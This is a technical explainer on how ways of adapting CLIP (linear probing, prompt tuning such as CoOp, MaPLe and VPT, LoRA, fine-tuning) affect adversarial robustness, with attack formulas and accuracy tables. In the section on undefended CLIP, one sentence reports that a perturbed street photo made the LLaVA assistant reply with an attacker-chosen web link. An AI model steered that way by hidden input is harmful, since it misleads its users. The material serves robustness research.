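# Adapting CLIP by linear probing, fine-tuning and prompt tuning, and the effect on adversarial robustness

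## What is CLIP, and what does an adversarial attack do to it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector. Training on 400 million captioned images from the internet placed both kinds of vector in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". This lets CLIP sort images into classes it wasn't trained on. For many tasks the result isn't accurate enough, so users adapt CLIP by training a new classifier on top of it, retraining some or all of its weights (fine-tuning), or learning a few extra input vectors used alongside the text or the image (prompt tuning).

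Like most image classifiers, CLIP can mislabel an image after small, deliberate changes, even when a person sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to label such images correctly. The adaptation methods change different amounts of the network, so the choice between them might make CLIP more or less robust.

### Two encoders and one training objective

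*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes two types of image encoder, a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer similar to those in language models. Each encoder ends with a linear projection so that the image and text vectors have the same length. In ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, the image encoder has about 88 million parameters, the text encoder has about 63 million, and each vector has 512 entries.

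Training works on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Write $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder. The closeness of image $x_i$ and text $t_j$ is their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\;\|g(t_j)\|}$$

The batch has $N$ true pairings and $N^2-N$ false ones. The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy that pushes the similarity of the true pairings up and that of the false ones down:

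$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the caption that belongs to image $i$ from the $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand term does the same for picking caption $i$'s image from the $N$ images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each choice included 32,767 wrong answers. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. It is learned during training, starting from 0.07, and they capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

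The CLIP team chose the contrastive objective for efficiency. Their earlier attempt, a network that predicted the exact words of a caption, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing that baseline's objective with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster. The contrastive loss matters for robustness because it does not require the image vector to stay where it is when the pixels change slightly. The only alteration the team made to training images was a random square crop.

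To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and runs all of them through the text encoder once. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the largest cosine similarity with the image vector:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP is not trained on the task. Radford and colleagues point out that the text vectors act as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. This set of vectors is called the head. A head can also be learned from labelled examples, and a learned head on top of a frozen image encoder is called a linear probe.

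CLIP can give a class a high probability even when its cosine similarity is only slightly above another's. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the dog sentence and 0.24 with the cat sentence. With a multiplier of 100, the scores become 27 and 24, and the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) gives about 95% for dog. An attacker still only needs to close a gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity.

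The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Radford and colleagues also found that zero-shot CLIP was quite weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours, recognising traffic signs and counting objects. People adapt CLIP for tasks like these.

### Attacks within a budget

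*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y$, an adversarial example is a valid image $z$ that is at most a distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ and that the classifier assigns to a different class.

Most of the work on CLIP measures an attack's change to an image by the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a cap on each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. The cap $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 1/255 allows each value to shift by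 one brightness level, and 4/255 allows four levels, about 1.6% of the full range.

Finding an adversarial example is a search for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It repeats one update:

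$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the true class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Although the method is called gradient descent, the attacker uses it to increase the loss. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but continues it through the image encoder to the pixels. This requires the model's weights, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the weights and gradients.

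For example, suppose one colour value of a pixel is originally 120 on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 4, it may range from 116 to 124. The search started at a random point in that range, and the value is now 123. The gradient here is +0.0008, so increasing the value slightly increases the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a step size of 2 it adds 2 and gets 125. This is outside the range, so the projection sets it to 124. If the gradient had been −0.0008, PGD would have subtracted 2 and reached 121, which is already within the range.

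One such change has almost no effect, but PGD changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because the changes that raise the loss mostly cancel those that lower it. Consistent with this, Xing and colleagues found that CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 61.61% with random noise of up to 4/255 and 61.51% without it, though the noise lowered accuracy by about four points on the small images of CIFAR-10.

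To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can fail badly on some defended models, partly because its step size is fixed and partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish when the model is very confident.

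Two other attacks appear in almost every table of results. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the cross-entropy loss with the margin between the highest wrong score and the correct one, so the search directly optimizes for a changed label. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks without hand-tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one that queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published models, and for all but one or two it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

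### How weak undefended CLIP is

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. It depends on the attack as well as the model, so a figure such as "30% robust" means little without the attack and the value of $\varepsilon$.

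PGD and CW attacks both reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured 85.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so the attack steers the image vector towards a wrong class every time rather than only blurring the evidence for the right one. Average accuracy over their 16 datasets fell from 61.51% to 0.06% under PGD and 0.07% under CW.

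The size of the perturbation budget makes some difference when the budget is small. The table compares Jiang and colleagues' results at 4/255 with Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255, both using ten steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 1/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 59.7 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 | 96.4 | 11.0 | 0.04 |
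| Caltech-101 | 85.7 | 14.67 | 0.60 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.5 | 2.70 | 0.06 |

Shifting colour values by a single brightness level is enough to make CLIP misclassify nearly every image in most datasets. CLIP is slightly more robust on Caltech-101 and STL-10, two collections of everyday objects on which its clean accuracy is high. But the CIFAR-10 results show that high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee this added robustness.

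A bigger encoder doesn't fix this. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the larger ViT-L/14 and described the original model as "completely non-robust". It also showed that models built on CLIP's encoder can inherit the weakness. LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about images, uses CLIP's image encoder with frozen weights. An attack at 4/255 cut LLaVA's captioning score on the COCO dataset from 115.5 to 3.1. In one demonstration, an altered street photograph made LLaVA reply with a web link chosen by the attacker instead of a description.

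### Robust to sketches, fragile to attacks

CLIP still has a reputation for robustness, but that reputation comes from a different test. Radford and colleagues evaluated it on seven datasets whose images differ naturally from ImageNet's, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and objects in unusual poses. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet do poorly on these datasets. A ResNet-101, for example, makes five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%.

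Nobody attacks the model in these tests. ImageNet-A, where the A stands for "adversarial", consists of unaltered pictures that are hard to classify. Accuracy on such collections is shifted-data accuracy, which is separate from robust accuracy. A large and varied training set plausibly helps with sketches because the web contains many of them, though Radford and colleagues did not claim to have isolated the cause. Such a training set offers no comparable protection against an attacker who uses the model's gradients to search for the worst change to a particular image. When a paper calls an adapted CLIP "robust", it is worth checking which kind of accuracy it reports, since a method can raise one and leave the other near zero.

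### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training: attack the training images afresh at every step, and train on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem in which every weight of the network is open to training. Adapting CLIP requires a distinction that their formula lacks, because most methods leave part of the model alone. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the frozen parameters, fixed at their starting values, and $\phi$ for the trainable ones:

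$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ L\big(x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i;\ \theta_0,\ \phi\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on image $i$, and the outer minimisation is the training. For a linear probe, $\phi$ contains only the head, and for text prompt tuning it contains a few vectors at the input of the text encoder. TeCoA, the earliest widely used defence for CLIP, trains the whole image encoder against fixed text vectors. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also writes TeCoA's objective with separate symbols for the two encoders' weights.

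Freezing parameters restricts only the defender, because the attacker's gradient with respect to $\delta_i$ still passes through both $\theta_0$ and $\phi$. The attacker can therefore exploit the frozen image encoder, while training can change only $\phi$. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Capacity is not the same as the number of trainable parameters, so this result doesn't settle the question for CLIP, but it gives some reason to suspect that methods with a very small $\phi$ will gain less from adversarial training.

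The inner attack also makes training compute-intensive, so researchers run it for only a few steps and save the stronger attacks for testing. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which is typical of recent practice, trains with two PGD steps at 1/255 or ten steps at 2/255, and tests with 100-step PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

### Three conditions for the comparison

Whether the adaptation method affects robustness can have a different answer under each of three conditions:

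- **No defence.** The user adapts ordinary CLIP on ordinary images, and an attacker then goes after the result. The starting point is so low that comparisons at 4/255 may show nothing but zeros. Any difference between methods has to come from smaller budgets or finer measures.
- **Training on attacked images.** The user starts from ordinary CLIP and solves the min-max problem during adaptation. The size and location of $\phi$ now matter directly, because they determine what the training can repair.
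- **A robust starting encoder.** Someone has already trained the image encoder adversarially, and the user adapts that encoder instead of the original. Here $\theta_0$ itself carries some protection, which adaptation may preserve or wear away.

The choice of encoder should be considered separately from the adaptation method, because it affects how robust a linear probe is. An attacker can move the vectors that the original CLIP encoder gives the probe almost anywhere. The vectors move much less under attack if the encoder is robust, even when the probe is trained in the same way on the same clean images.

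## What does each way of adapting CLIP change in the model?

Adaptation methods differ mainly in where they place their trainable parameters. A linear probe acts after the image encoder, and text prompt tuning acts at the input of the text encoder, so both leave the image vector $f(x)$ unchanged. Most other methods alter the image encoder or its input, which changes $f(x)$. If the class vectors still come from the text encoder, a user can add a class by typing its name, but a learned head has no vector for a class that was missing from its training data.

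To compare sizes, take CLIP ViT-B/16 on a task with 100 classes. The image encoder cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds one more token, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Twelve Transformer layers update all 197 tokens, and a final projection shortens the class token to the 512 numbers of CLIP's shared space. Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *MaPLe*, a paper on joint image and text prompts, describe the encoder in roughly this form:

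$$[c_i, E_i] = L_i([c_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]),\quad i=1,\dots,12, \qquad f(x) = \text{Proj}(c_{12})$$

Here $L_i$ is layer $i$, $c_i$ is the class token after that layer, and $E_i$ holds the 196 patch tokens. Square brackets join the tokens into one sequence. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a small network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. The text encoder has the same general structure, with tokens of 512 numbers. Most of the parameter counts below are products of these sizes.

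### Linear probe

A linear probe replaces the text vectors with one learned weight vector $w_k$ and one learned bias $b_k$ per class:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ \big(w_k\cdot f(x) + b_k\big)$$

Linear probing keeps both encoders frozen and trains a linear head on the image encoder's output. The adapted model doesn't use the text encoder. The head has 100 × 512 weights and 100 biases, for a total of 51,300 trainable parameters. Training takes little compute because a user can run every training image through the image encoder once, store the vectors and fit the head to them.

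Zero-shot classification has almost the same form, with a text vector in place of $w_k$ and no bias. In *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) therefore start the learned head from the text vectors of the class names, which they recommend over random values. Their formula has no biases, which reduces the parameter count to 51,200.

The adapted model can only choose among its 100 classes. A user could add the text vector of a 101st class, but training has changed the other 100 vectors, so the new class's scores may not be comparable with theirs.

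### Text prompts: CoOp and CoCoOp

The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, report that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech-101 by more than five points. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the search for good words with gradient descent. The text encoder normally looks up a 512-number vector for each word before its first layer. CoOp keeps those vectors for the class name, written $e_k$ below, and learns $M$ free vectors to go around it:

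$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, e_k], \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

The learned vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real word. All of CLIP's weights stay frozen, but the gradient of the classification loss passes back through the text encoder to $v_1,\dots,v_M$. With the default of 16 vectors shared by all classes, CoOp has 16 × 512 = 8,192 trainable parameters.

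In CoOp, the text encoder still produces the head. After training, the user can run the 100 prompts through the encoder and keep only the resulting class vectors. CoOp is then a linear classifier on $f(x)$, so a linear probe could in principle represent any decision rule that CoOp can. But training can set a probe's 51,200 weights independently, whereas CoOp adjusts 8,192 numbers in the input to the frozen text encoder, which moves all the class vectors together.

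A user can add a new class to CoOp just by inserting another $e_k$, but CoOp doesn't classify unseen classes very well. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, trained CoOp on half the classes of each of 11 datasets and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy on the unseen classes was 63.22%, against 74.22% for CLIP with hand-written prompts, because the learned context had overfitted to the training classes. CoOp also has a class-specific version with a separate set of 16 vectors for every class. That version needs 819,200 parameters for 100 classes and has no straightforward way to handle a new class, because training produced no context for it.

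The 2022 paper's remedy is CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), which shifts the context vectors by an amount that depends on the image:

$$v_m(x) = v_m + h_\theta\big(f(x)\big), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k(x))\big)$$

The small network $h_\theta$, called the Meta-Net in the paper, reduces the 512-number image vector to 32 numbers and expands it back to 512. Its two weight matrices have 32,768 entries. Adding four context vectors of 512 numbers each brings the total to 34,816, the figure in the paper. This count leaves out the 544 biases that two ordinary linear layers of this size would have. CLIP's weights stay frozen, and the head still comes from text but now differs for every image.

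CoCoOp raised accuracy on unseen classes to 71.69%, still slightly below hand-written prompts. To test whether CoCoOp's extra parameters explained its gain over CoOp, Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors, or 30,720 parameters. On unseen ImageNet classes, this larger CoOp scored 65.34%, compared with 67.88% for CoOp with four vectors and 70.43% for CoCoOp. The gain seems to come from conditioning on the image. This also makes CoCoOp slower, because with 100 classes the text encoder has to process 100 prompts for every image. Zhou and colleagues trained it with a batch size of one.

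Neither CoOp nor CoCoOp changes the image encoder. Khattak and colleagues point out that both produce the same image vectors as CLIP. In CoCoOp, the pixels also influence the class vectors, but only through $f(x)$. An attacker therefore faces the original image encoder with different class vectors.

### Visual prompts in pixels and as tokens

The simplest visual prompt is a learned pattern $v$ that the user adds to the pixels of every image:

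$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f(x+v),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

Both encoders stay frozen and the head can be built from text, so new class names can still be added. If $v$ fills a frame 30 pixels wide around the edge of a 224 by 224 colour image, it has 69,840 trainable values. Loedeman, Stol and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Generation Networks for Input-Space Adaptation of Frozen Vision Transformers*, note that this is the same setting as adversarial reprogramming, an older technique that adapts a network to a different dataset by changing only its input. Like the attacker's $\delta$ in the min-max problem, $v$ changes the model's input. But training chooses $v$ to lower the loss, the same $v$ is used for every image, and its size isn't limited to a few brightness levels.

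Visual prompt tuning (VPT) inserts learned tokens instead. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, developed it on Vision Transformers that had learned from labelled ImageNet-21k images, with no text encoder involved. In VPT-Shallow, a set of learned tokens $P_0$ joins the patch tokens at the first layer and travels with them through the rest of the network. In VPT-Deep, every layer gets its own learned tokens:

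$$[c_i,\ \_,\ E_i] = L_i([c_{i-1},\ P_{i-1},\ E_{i-1}]),\quad i=1,\dots,12$$

The underscore marks outputs that the model discards. Each layer computes new values at the positions of the learned tokens, and the next layer replaces them with its own learned tokens. Ten tokens in each of 12 layers add 12 × 10 × 768 = 92,160 parameters, while ten tokens at the first layer alone add 7,680. Jia and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 tokens per layer and get about 0.46 million parameters for VPT-Deep, or 0.53% of a ViT-Base.

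Those counts exclude the head. The original VPT learns a head on the class token, which adds 76,900 parameters for 100 classes if the head takes all 768 numbers as input. A head on CLIP's projected vector adds 51,300. A learned head limits the model to its training classes, but visual prompts don't require one. Khattak and colleagues tested deep visual prompts in CLIP while keeping the class vectors from text, and their version could still classify unseen classes. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe VPT as learning a classifier along with the tokens. So a model called "VPT on CLIP" may or may not be able to classify unseen classes, depending on its head.

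A token at the first layer is close to being a patch of pixels. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) likens VPT-Shallow to adding learnable pixels to the image, and Loedeman and colleagues show how to do the conversion. The step from patch to token is linear, so they subtract the position vector $e_{\text{pos}}$ from a learned token $p$ and multiply by the pseudo-inverse of the projection matrix:

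$$\text{patch}(p) = (p - e_{\text{pos}})\,W_{\text{patch}}^{+}$$

They worked with ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/16, a 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values, the same number as a token. The user can attach the resulting patches to the bottom of the image and send the enlarged image to a model on someone else's server. This doesn't generally work for VPT-Deep, because most of its tokens enter after the image has passed through one or more layers.

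Later methods also vary the tokens from image to image. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes prompts learned directly in training from prompts that a small network generates for each image. Loedeman and colleagues' Prompt Generation Network generates them by mixing vectors from a learned library in proportions that depend on the image. CoCoOp similarly adjusts its text context to each image.

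### Joint prompts: MaPLe

MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning) puts learned tokens into both encoders and ties them together. Write $T_i$ for layer $i$ of the text encoder, $W_i$ for the word tokens and $P_i$ for the learned text tokens. For the first $J$ layers, Khattak and colleagues use:

$$[\_,\ W_i] = T_i([P_{i-1},\ W_{i-1}]), \qquad [c_i,\ E_i,\ \_] = L_i([c_{i-1},\ E_{i-1},\ F_{i-1}(P_{i-1})])$$

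The coupling function $F_i$ is a linear layer that turns each 512-number text token into a 768-number image token. MaPLe therefore has no independent image tokens, and the gradient from the image side flows back into the text tokens. After layer $J$, the model inserts no new tokens, and the existing ones pass through the remaining layers. CLIP's weights stay frozen. The prompted text encoder produces the head, so the model can use new class names.

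In the standard setting, with two tokens in each of the first nine layers, the text tokens have 9,216 parameters and the nine coupling layers have 3,545,856, including biases, for a total of about 3.56 million. MaPLe therefore trains far more parameters than VPT-Deep, but it needs the coupling layers only during training. The image tokens $F_i(P_i)$ don't depend on the image, so a user can compute them once after training and discard the coupling layers, which leaves 23,040 numbers to store for the two encoders.

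Khattak and colleagues compared coupling the image and text tokens with learning them separately. Coupling left accuracy on the training classes almost unchanged and raised it by about one point on unseen classes.

### Biases, adapters and LoRA

Three common methods make small changes inside the image encoder's layers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them as $W_0z + \Delta W z$, where $z$ is the input to a layer, $W_0$ is the frozen original weight matrix and $\Delta W$ is what the method learns. This formula describes LoRA exactly and the other two methods more loosely.

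BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by a weight matrix:

$$z' = W_0 z + b, \qquad b \text{ trainable}$$

The weight matrices and the text encoder stay frozen. A standard ViT-Base layer has 8,448 biases across its attention, MLP and normalisation steps, so 12 layers have 101,376. The storage figures in *Visual Prompt Tuning* likewise imply about 0.1 million per task. A trained bias shifts every token of every image by the same amount where it is added, but its effect on the final vector varies between images because the layers that follow are nonlinear.

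An adapter is a small extra network with a shortcut around it:

$$z' = z + U\,\sigma(Dz)$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the token to a shorter vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result to full length. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, place one adapter after the MLP in every layer. Li and colleagues shorten the vector by a factor of eight, from 768 numbers to 96. One adapter of that size in each layer gives about 1.78 million trainable parameters in total. The original weights stay frozen, but every token now also passes through the adapters.

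Wang and colleagues describe CLIP-Adapter as adding two linear layers on top of CLIP's encoders, so the encoders' own output doesn't change. Their comparison also includes Tip-Adapter, which builds a lookup table from the training examples.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

$$z' = (W_0 + BA)\,z, \qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times 768},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{768\times r}$$

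The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can have. Implementations usually start $B$ at zero, so training begins from the unmodified CLIP. Hua and colleagues apply LoRA to the matrices that produce queries and values in the attention step. In this step, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's output.

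With $r=16$, each update needs 2 × 16 × 768 = 24,576 parameters. LoRA updates two matrices in each of 12 layers, so it trains 589,824 parameters in total, as many as there are in a single full 768 by 768 matrix. Li and colleagues also update the key and output matrices, which would double the count at the same rank. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

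Hua and colleagues learn a new head alongside each of these methods, which again adds 51,300 parameters in the running example, so their models can't predict new classes. A user who keeps the text head can still add a class by typing its name, but the image encoder has been adapted to other classes and the text encoder has not changed to match.

### The last blocks, or everything

Partial fine-tuning unfreezes some of the original weights. A common choice is the last few layers, also called blocks. For the last four of CLIP's 12, the forward pass is:

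$$f(x) = \text{Proj}\big(L_{12}^{\phi}\circ L_{11}^{\phi}\circ L_{10}^{\phi}\circ L_{9}^{\phi}\circ L_8\circ\cdots\circ L_1(x)\big)$$

The model applies the layers from right to left, and $\phi$ marks the trainable ones. For any image, the first eight layers produce the same activations as in the original CLIP. Each layer has about 7.1 million parameters, so the last four have about 28 million. Wang and colleagues use this setting by default, with a learned head that starts from the text vectors. They set the learning rate to $10^{-3}$ for the head and $10^{-6}$ for the encoder, because the head's weights need to change much more.

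Full fine-tuning of the image encoder uses the same forward pass with all 12 layers, the patch projection and the other weights open to training:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ w_k\cdot f_\phi(x)$$

That is about 86 million parameters. The $w_k$ can be a learned head or, as in the defence TeCoA, frozen text vectors. One can also train both encoders with CLIP's original contrastive loss. All of CLIP's roughly 150 million parameters can then change, and the class vectors come from the retrained text encoder.

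A fully fine-tuned model with a text head can accept a new class name but may not classify that class well. Khattak and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning degrades the joint image-text space that CLIP learned. Training moves image embeddings towards the class vectors of one task, and nothing keeps the image embeddings of other classes near the embeddings of their names.

Full fine-tuning also takes much more storage when there are many tasks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with 24 tasks, it required the equivalent of 24.02 full models, while VPT-Deep required 1.18 because all the tasks shared one frozen encoder.

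### Why a few parameters can have a large effect

It's tempting to treat the parameter count as a measure of how much a method changes the model. For visual tokens this is clearly wrong, and the attention step shows why. Take one attention head (one of several parallel copies of the step) and let $o_i$ be the output for patch $i$, a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens. Now add one learned token $p$ with value $u_p$. If $a_{ij}$ is the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, the new output is:

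$$o_i' = (1-\rho_i)\,o_i + \rho_i\,u_p, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{e^{a_{ip}}}{e^{a_{ip}} + \sum_{j} e^{a_{ij}}}$$

The learned token receives a share $\rho_i$ of the patch's attention, and its value contributes that share of the head's output for the patch. If all the original matches are 0, a learned token that also has a match of 0 receives 1/198 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If training raises its match to 5, its share becomes $e^5/(e^5+197)$, or about 43%. One vector of 768 numbers can then replace almost half of this head's output for every patch at once. The share also depends on the patch's query, so the same token affects different images differently.

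Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so a prompt token added at the first layer can alter every later activation, including the final image vector. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes the same process, in which the weights stay frozen but each layer's output changes because the image tokens interact with the prompts. VPT-Deep adds prompts at every layer.

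The formula also shows that a learned token scales down all of a patch's original attention weights by the same factor in the layer where the token enters. Within that layer, the token therefore can't change how much the patch attends to one neighbour relative to another. LoRA on the query matrix can change this directly, while a prompt can do so only indirectly, by changing the tokens that reach the next layer.

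A few tokens can have a large effect. In tests by Loedeman and colleagues, adding learned tokens that were the same for every image raised the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 from 63.1% to 72.1%. Their default is eight tokens, or 6,144 numbers. However, *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) found VPT-Deep much harder to train in models like CLIP than in ordinary Vision Transformers. It attributes part of the difficulty to the random starting values of the tokens in each layer, which are likely to disturb the output significantly before training has made them useful.

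Conversely, a large count of trainable parameters can overstate how much the model changes. Full fine-tuning can change 86 million parameters, but with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a short training run, each may barely change. The count is useful for working out how much to store and, roughly, how flexible the method is. To measure how much the model has changed, one has to compare its outputs before and after adaptation.

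The table gives the parameter counts for CLIP ViT-B/16 with 100 classes. Only the linear probe's count includes a learned head. For the other methods, a learned head would add 51,300 parameters if it takes CLIP's 512-number vector as input.

| Method | Place of change | Trainable parameters | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | After the image encoder | 51,300 | Learned |
| CoOp, 16 shared vectors | Input of the text encoder | 8,192 | From text |
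| CoCoOp, 4 vectors and Meta-Net | Input of the text encoder, adjusted for each image | 34,816 | From text, recomputed for each image |
| Pixel prompt, 30-pixel frame | Pixels of the image | 69,840 | From text |
| VPT-Deep, 10 tokens per layer | Input of every image-encoder layer | 92,160 | Learned in the original; text also possible |
| MaPLe, 2 tokens in 9 layers | First 9 layers of both encoders | About 3.56 million | From text |
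| BitFit | Biases throughout the image encoder | About 0.1 million | Usually learned |
| Adapters, reduced to 96 numbers | After the MLP in every image-encoder layer | About 1.78 million | Usually learned |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Query and value matrices of the image encoder | 589,824 | Usually learned |
| Last four blocks | Layers 9 to 12 of the image encoder | About 28 million | Usually learned |
| Full fine-tuning, image encoder | All image-encoder weights | About 86 million | Learned or from text |
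| Full fine-tuning, both encoders | All of CLIP's weights | About 150 million | From text |

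## Which methods do best on ordinary and on shifted images?

The number of parameters a method trains is a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on CLIP ViT-B/16, tuning them on 16 labelled images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on no shifted images. They measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images and on four shifted sets: ImageNet-V2 (a repeat of the original data collection), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified).

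| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| CoOp | 71.7 | 59.2 |
| CoCoOp (figures from its own paper) | 71.0 | 59.9 |
| MaPLe | 71.2 | 60.4 |
| VPT-Shallow | 72.8 | 60.8 |
| VPT-Deep | 72.8 | 59.1 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 71.6 | 58.0 |
| Tip-Adapter-F (a trained version of Tip-Adapter) | 73.6 | 59.6 |
| Linear probe | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, image encoder | 72.8 | 61.3 |
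| Last four blocks of the image encoder | 74.3 | 61.2 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning, both encoders | 74.3 | 58.2 |

A linear probe beats every prompt method on ImageNet, and fine-tuning the last four blocks adds about half a point there and one point on the shifted sets. The differences on shifted images are small, and some of the apparent gain over zero-shot CLIP probably comes from better text. CuPL, which customizes the prompts for each class and uses no training images, scored 69.6% on ImageNet and averaged 60.0% on the shifted sets, where it beat CoOp, VPT-Deep and both adapter methods. Wang and colleagues also initialized their learned heads with text vectors averaged over 80 prompts per class.

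### How many blocks to fine-tune

Wang and colleagues next varied how many blocks they trained, counting back from the output. They trained either the image encoder with the usual cross-entropy loss or both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss.

| Blocks trained | Cross-entropy: ImageNet (%) | Cross-entropy: shifted (%) | Contrastive: ImageNet (%) | Contrastive: shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
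| Top linear layer only | 73.9 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
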